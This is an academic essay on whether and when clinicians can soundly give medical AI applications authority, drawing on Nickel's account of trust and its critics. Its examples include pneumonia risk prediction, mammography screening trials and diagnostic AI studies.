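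Nickel can meet part of this objection, because practitioners can have a duty to test and monitor a system even if they cannot predict each mistake. Cooper was at fault at Quebec because he went beyond what had been tested, whether or not he knew which part of the bridge would give way. But practitioners might test and monitor a system properly and still miss a fault that nobody could have found. The clinician would then have a faulty score and no one to blame for it. Nickel allows for this by saying that practitioners have their obligation "other things equal". The failure of a trusted application is therefore not always a wrong, and some of what settles the clinician's question may not result from anyone's decision.

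### Rival accounts

Durán and Pozzi sort defences of trust in AI into four groups. Some philosophers attribute limited agency to the software. Ferrario and colleagues leave normative expectations out of trust, and Sutrop places all the trust in people. Nickel is alone in his group because he keeps normative expectations without assigning moral obligations to the software. Durán and Pozzi object that his account leaves the "locus of our trust" unclear, since practitioners are ultimately responsible when things go wrong and the account may amount to trust in them.

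Other readers classify Nickel's account as reductive. Starke and Ienca (2022) praise it as a "convincing reductive approach", while Hatherley rejects it for being reductive. This confusion is a drawback of Nickel's decision to leave open what discretionary trust reduces to. He can defend discretionary trust without first settling the question, but his critics can then choose the version they find easiest to attack.

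Starke and Ienca nevertheless build their own definition on his, with the user's trust resting on an assessment of the system. They point out that a user who checks every recommendation against current guidelines is not trusting the system in this sense. They are mainly interested in whether people trust for good reasons. In one of their cases, a patient follows a sound AI system's advice on medication merely because the system is convenient to use. The advice helps her, but the same habit could lead her to follow a dangerous system. The case also departs from Nickel's account, in which clinicians grant the authority, and concerns the user's reasons for trusting more than the practitioners' duties.

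Starke and colleagues used the Berlin key to credit AI with a weak form of agency. In *Intentional machines*, they advise users to consider the makers' intentions as well as a system's reliability and competence. If a system discriminates, for example, users have less reason to trust its intentions. Durán and Pozzi ask how such weak agency could support responsibility, and whether these systems are supposed to be as accountable as people. Nickel does not have to answer these questions, because his account does not require the software to have agency. He can still accept the practical advice to ask what the makers wanted, since a score built to save money may not measure what a clinician thinks it measures.

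De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, ask whether the hospitals and health systems that use AI deserve trust, and set aside whether anyone can trust the AI itself. They begin with Katherine Hawley's view that to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment one believes they have. Hawley applied this only to individuals, and De Proost and Pozzi extend it to institutions. They add that people may have to rely on an institution they distrust, because they are ill and have nowhere else to go. They also argue that people may reasonably distrust an institution that shows no commitment to them when it ought to have one.

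One of De Proost and Pozzi's examples is NarxCare, American software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Patients have no effective way to find out what raised their scores or to clear their records, and doctors may believe the score over a patient's own account of her pain. The doctor may be satisfied with the software, which gives her the estimate she asked for, while a patient with a wrongly high score goes without treatment. On Nickel's account, AI practitioners owe this patient due care, but they owe the duty he regards as distinctive of trust to the doctor. On De Proost and Pozzi's approach, the patient has a complaint against the institution that treats her.

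It also helps with the question of how practitioners share their duty when many have worked on the same application, which Nickel does not answer in detail. De Proost and Pozzi argue that people can hold a hospital accountable as an organisation, as they already do for the care it provides, without first identifying the employee at fault. This is compatible with the reductive view, which refers to institutions as well as people. However, a hospital that bought its software may know little about how the supplier built it, so it can answer to patients only if it can get that information from the supplier.

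## When should a clinician give an AI application this authority?

A clinician can trust an AI application that does not deserve her trust, so Nickel offers four questions for judging whether that trust is sound. Which question is she giving the application authority over? Are there good epistemic and pragmatic reasons to do so? Does she have access to those reasons? Is the authority properly limited? He applies these questions to software that predicts hospital readmission.

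### Which question does she hand over?

One of Nickel's examples is software that uses a patient's health record to work out which intervention is most likely to keep her from being readmitted. This is harder than predicting how likely she is to be readmitted. A model may have learned that patients who live alone are readmitted more often, which improves its predictions but does not show whether a home visit, a phone call or a change of drugs would lower the risk. A doctor with good grounds for trusting the software's predictions may not yet have grounds for letting it choose the intervention.

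Hatherley describes a case in which confusing two such questions could have killed people. Rich Caruana and colleagues were developing a system to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, and it classed those with asthma as low risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that treatment, but a doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed care.

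### Are there good reasons to hand it over?

The main epistemic reason is reliability, and the pragmatic ones include lower costs and more consistent decisions. Some reasons are both epistemic and pragmatic. For example, the software may make it easier to compare interventions and learn which work best. Nickel does not say how to weigh these reasons against each other. Under his definition, though, saving money alone gives a doctor a reason to use the software but not to trust it.

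Many medical AI applications are opaque, meaning nobody, including their designers, can follow how they reach a particular output. Nickel holds that reliability can still justify giving them authority. He cites Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). On their view, called computational reliabilism, doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable most of the time. For example, a doctor can accept a chemotherapy dose from a program whose calculations she cannot follow if she has good evidence that the program is reliable.

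Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare a system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects something real or a quirk of the model. They can also look at the system's record of successes and failures, and ask experts. The evidence may not carry over from one hospital to another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

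They also doubt that explanations can replace such evidence. Suppose a second program produces a heat map showing which parts of a skin image led the first program to diagnose cancer. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the program that drew it may be as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it does not apply to a short decision tree that a doctor can read for herself.

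Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability is enough to justify acting on a result. They imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, exposing babies to side effects even if they would never have become ill. Others would wait for symptoms and risk treating too late. Both groups accept the prediction, and both say they are putting safety first. In Nickel's terms, reliability could justify giving the algorithm authority over whether sepsis is likely, but not over whether to treat.

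*Response* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Ethics, also criticizes Durán and Jongsma's article. It argues that they treat AI and machine learning as a single thing, wrongly assume that an unexplained correlation makes a system opaque, and ignore established methods in economics, biostatistics and epidemiology for handling uncertainty and finding causes. It recommends that ethicists focus on rigorous validation, transparent performance measures, causal inference and accountability.

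The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Durán and Jongsma already count validation as a kind of evidence. The point about causes is a more serious objection. The pneumonia system could have passed a test on old hospital records, because patients with asthma had survived more often. A hospital needs a trial or a careful causal analysis to find out whether acting on the system's predictions helps patients.

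### The case for systems that clinicians can understand

Hatherley thinks supporters of opaque systems pay too much attention to accuracy. In his thesis, partly in a chapter written with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, he replies to the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice". London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

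Hatherley and his co-authors answer that patients benefit from an accurate system only if clinicians use it well. People often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would improve their decisions, especially when the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80 cases out of 100. An opaque model is right in 90, but they follow it only half the time. A simpler model is right in 87, and they follow it nine times out of ten. If they are equally good at choosing when to follow each model, they will be right in about 85 cases with the opaque model and about 86 with the simpler one. These figures are invented, but they show how a less accurate model could help patients more.

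The trade-off may also be smaller than London assumed. Hatherley and his co-authors cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often perform as well as neural networks on structured data such as medical records. Caruana's team could have corrected the neural network's mistake about asthma, but they avoided using the network for pneumonia partly because they could not tell what other mistakes it contained.

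Hatherley adds that a doctor who cannot follow a system's reasoning may be unable to tell a patient why an operation is especially risky for her. Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor has to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. That explanation covers much of what patients need to know, but it does not tell a patient why the risk is high in her case.

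A hospital should therefore measure how well clinicians and software perform together, because testing the software alone can be misleading. Systems that are not interpretable may still deserve authority.

### Does the clinician have access to the reasons?

For Nickel, the clinician must be able to learn the good reasons for giving an application this authority, whether by helping to design it, through training, from the hospital's technology coordinator or by using the software. It is not enough for those reasons to exist in a supplier's files. The interface can also help the clinician learn them. A percentage chance of readmission within thirty days for each patient suggests that the software has compared her record with those of similar patients. A label such as "high risk" suggests that someone has also made a practical decision about which patients need attention.

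Nickel warns against confusing these reasons with an explanation of a single output. The screen might show that a patient's score is high because she was admitted twice last year. That may help the doctor understand the score, but it does not show that the software is right often enough to deserve authority. Evidence about many other patients can show that, and the doctor may have it before seeing any scores.

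Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, go further and argue that explanations are unlikely to increase a doctor's justified trust in a system. As in the earlier account of simple trust, they take trusting a system to mean relying on it with little checking. To increase justified trust, an explanation would therefore have to give the doctor good reason to think the system reliable, and so lead her to check it less. But explanations do not measure reliability, and a doctor who studies one before accepting an output is checking more.

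Ferrario and Loi give the example of an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than doctors like him. Then a heat map explaining the system's answer shows that it depended mostly on parts of the image far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations can give patients reason to trust the doctor and the software as a pair, partly because the doctor does not trust the software completely.

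On Nickel's account, the dermatologist can trust the system and still check its work, ready to overrule it when something looks wrong. Ferrario and Loi's argument supports his distinction, because the heat map helps the dermatologist decide when to take authority back, not whether to grant it.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the system's output alone, and better at telling when to overrule it. Other studies they cite found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models, and that explanations sometimes made people rely on a system too much. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations as useful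 approximations, not as a complete solution.

A doctor could have a perfect explanation of a score and still not know what else the hospital does with the software. Managers might use it to compare doctors' performance, or to compare the cost of their care with its results. If a doctor does not know about such a use and would not endorse it, Nickel considers her trust unsound, even if every score is accurate. She might overrule the software whenever she thinks it is wrong, without knowing that her managers count how often she does.

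A clinician's reasons for giving an AI application this authority can also go out of date. Hatherley and Sparrow describe adaptive systems, which continue to learn after a hospital installs them. Their performance can vary between hospitals and change over time, so what a clinician learned about a system in training in January may no longer be true in June.

### Is the authority properly limited?

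Nickel mentions three ways trust can become too broad or too strong. One is function creep, the use of data or software for a purpose other than its original one. For example, a hospital might introduce an application to improve a department's results and then use it to judge individual employees. This overlaps with hidden secondary uses, but telling the staff about the new purpose does not make it appropriate.

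Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, even when one's own judgement should raise doubts. A doctor may start from the software's diagnosis and not move far enough from it when the evidence supports a different one. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's, or wait thirty seconds for its answer.

Deskilling is the loss of abilities that people need to practise to keep. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for it at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in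 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the period was short. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop. The study also did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether the effect lasts.

If deskilling caused the drop, limiting an application to a narrow question is not enough. The colonoscopy software only helped to find polyps, and the doctors seem to have become worse at finding them. A hospital may also need to limit how often doctors use the software, so that they keep practising without it. Deskilling could even distort Nickel's question about reliability, because software can come to make fewer mistakes than the doctors when the doctors get worse.

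The limits should also leave room for doctors to disagree with the system. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again, and the guidelines do not settle the matter. Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that the doctor should defer to the system, overrule it or ask another doctor. Each response may be right in some cases, and the doctor and the system may both be partly right. A hospital that expected its doctors to always follow the system's recommendation would give the system more authority than its record could justify.

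### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial is a good test for Nickel's four questions, but the answers below are not his, and the researchers did not use his framework.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the rest, whereas two read every mammogram in the comparison group. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram and influenced where they looked. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

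There were good reasons for this arrangement. At screening, radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers that came to light then or before the next screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two readers. Using AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that it reduced reading work by 44 percent, from 2,000 readings per 1,000 women to about 1,120. The trial also tested radiologists and software together, as Hatherley's argument requires.

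The benefit to patients is less certain. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The results are good reason to think that the software can save radiologists' time in a screening programme without missing more cancers, but they do not show that it saves lives.

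A radiologist can learn these reasons from the published results without seeing an explanation of any score. But if she works elsewhere or with different software, she also needs evidence from her own clinic. She may not be the one who grants the authority, since a screening programme normally decides how many radiologists read each scan.

The software had fairly limited authority because a radiologist read every mammogram, unlike in the Finnish test of chest X-ray software. But a radiologist who reads a scan alone and knows that its score is low may look less carefully. The trial's results include any such effect that occurred during the trial, but they do not show whether radiologists' skills will decline over many years. A clinic would also have to decide whether managers may use the scores to rank its radiologists.

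### Could AI displace physicians?

Hatherley fears that superior software will displace physicians' authority. Nickel replies that any replacement would be gradual, because developers build tools for particular tasks and a physician would become unnecessary only after all her tasks had gone to tools or other people. He accepts that something valuable in the relationship between patient and physician might be lost even if each transfer passed his four questions.

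Nickel expects physicians to take on new roles, especially as researchers and managers of care. Medicine will need new research because diseases and treatments change and old data become less useful. Patients will also have to trust the physicians who ask them to take part in studies. On managing care, he quotes a radiologist who thinks patients are unlikely to accept treatment entirely by machines in the near future.

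A more recent study makes the gradual picture less reassuring. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

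The result for emergency cases matters more for Hatherley's fear, since a generalist would normally send very hard cases to specialists. MAI-DxO also selected questions and tests and produced a diagnosis. If one system can do all these connected tasks, much of a physician's work could pass to software at once.

However, a simulated patient is easier to question than a frightened one who leaves things out, and the study did not test whether real patients would do better. Authority over a whole diagnosis is also hard to limit. Each test costs money and may cause discomfort or harm, so the system would have to weigh these against what the test might reveal. The results strongly support consulting such a system but do not yet justify letting it manage a patient's diagnosis alone.

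The new roles Nickel describes for physicians answer only part of Hatherley's fear. Medicine needs new research, but it doesn't follow that physicians must do it, and adaptive systems could do some of the updating. The role of care manager is more secure, at least while patients want a person to look after them. But Hatherley was worried about physicians' authority over medical questions, and a physician could lose that authority and still keep her job. Her patients might trust her to explain their options and look after them, but expect the software to work out what is wrong.
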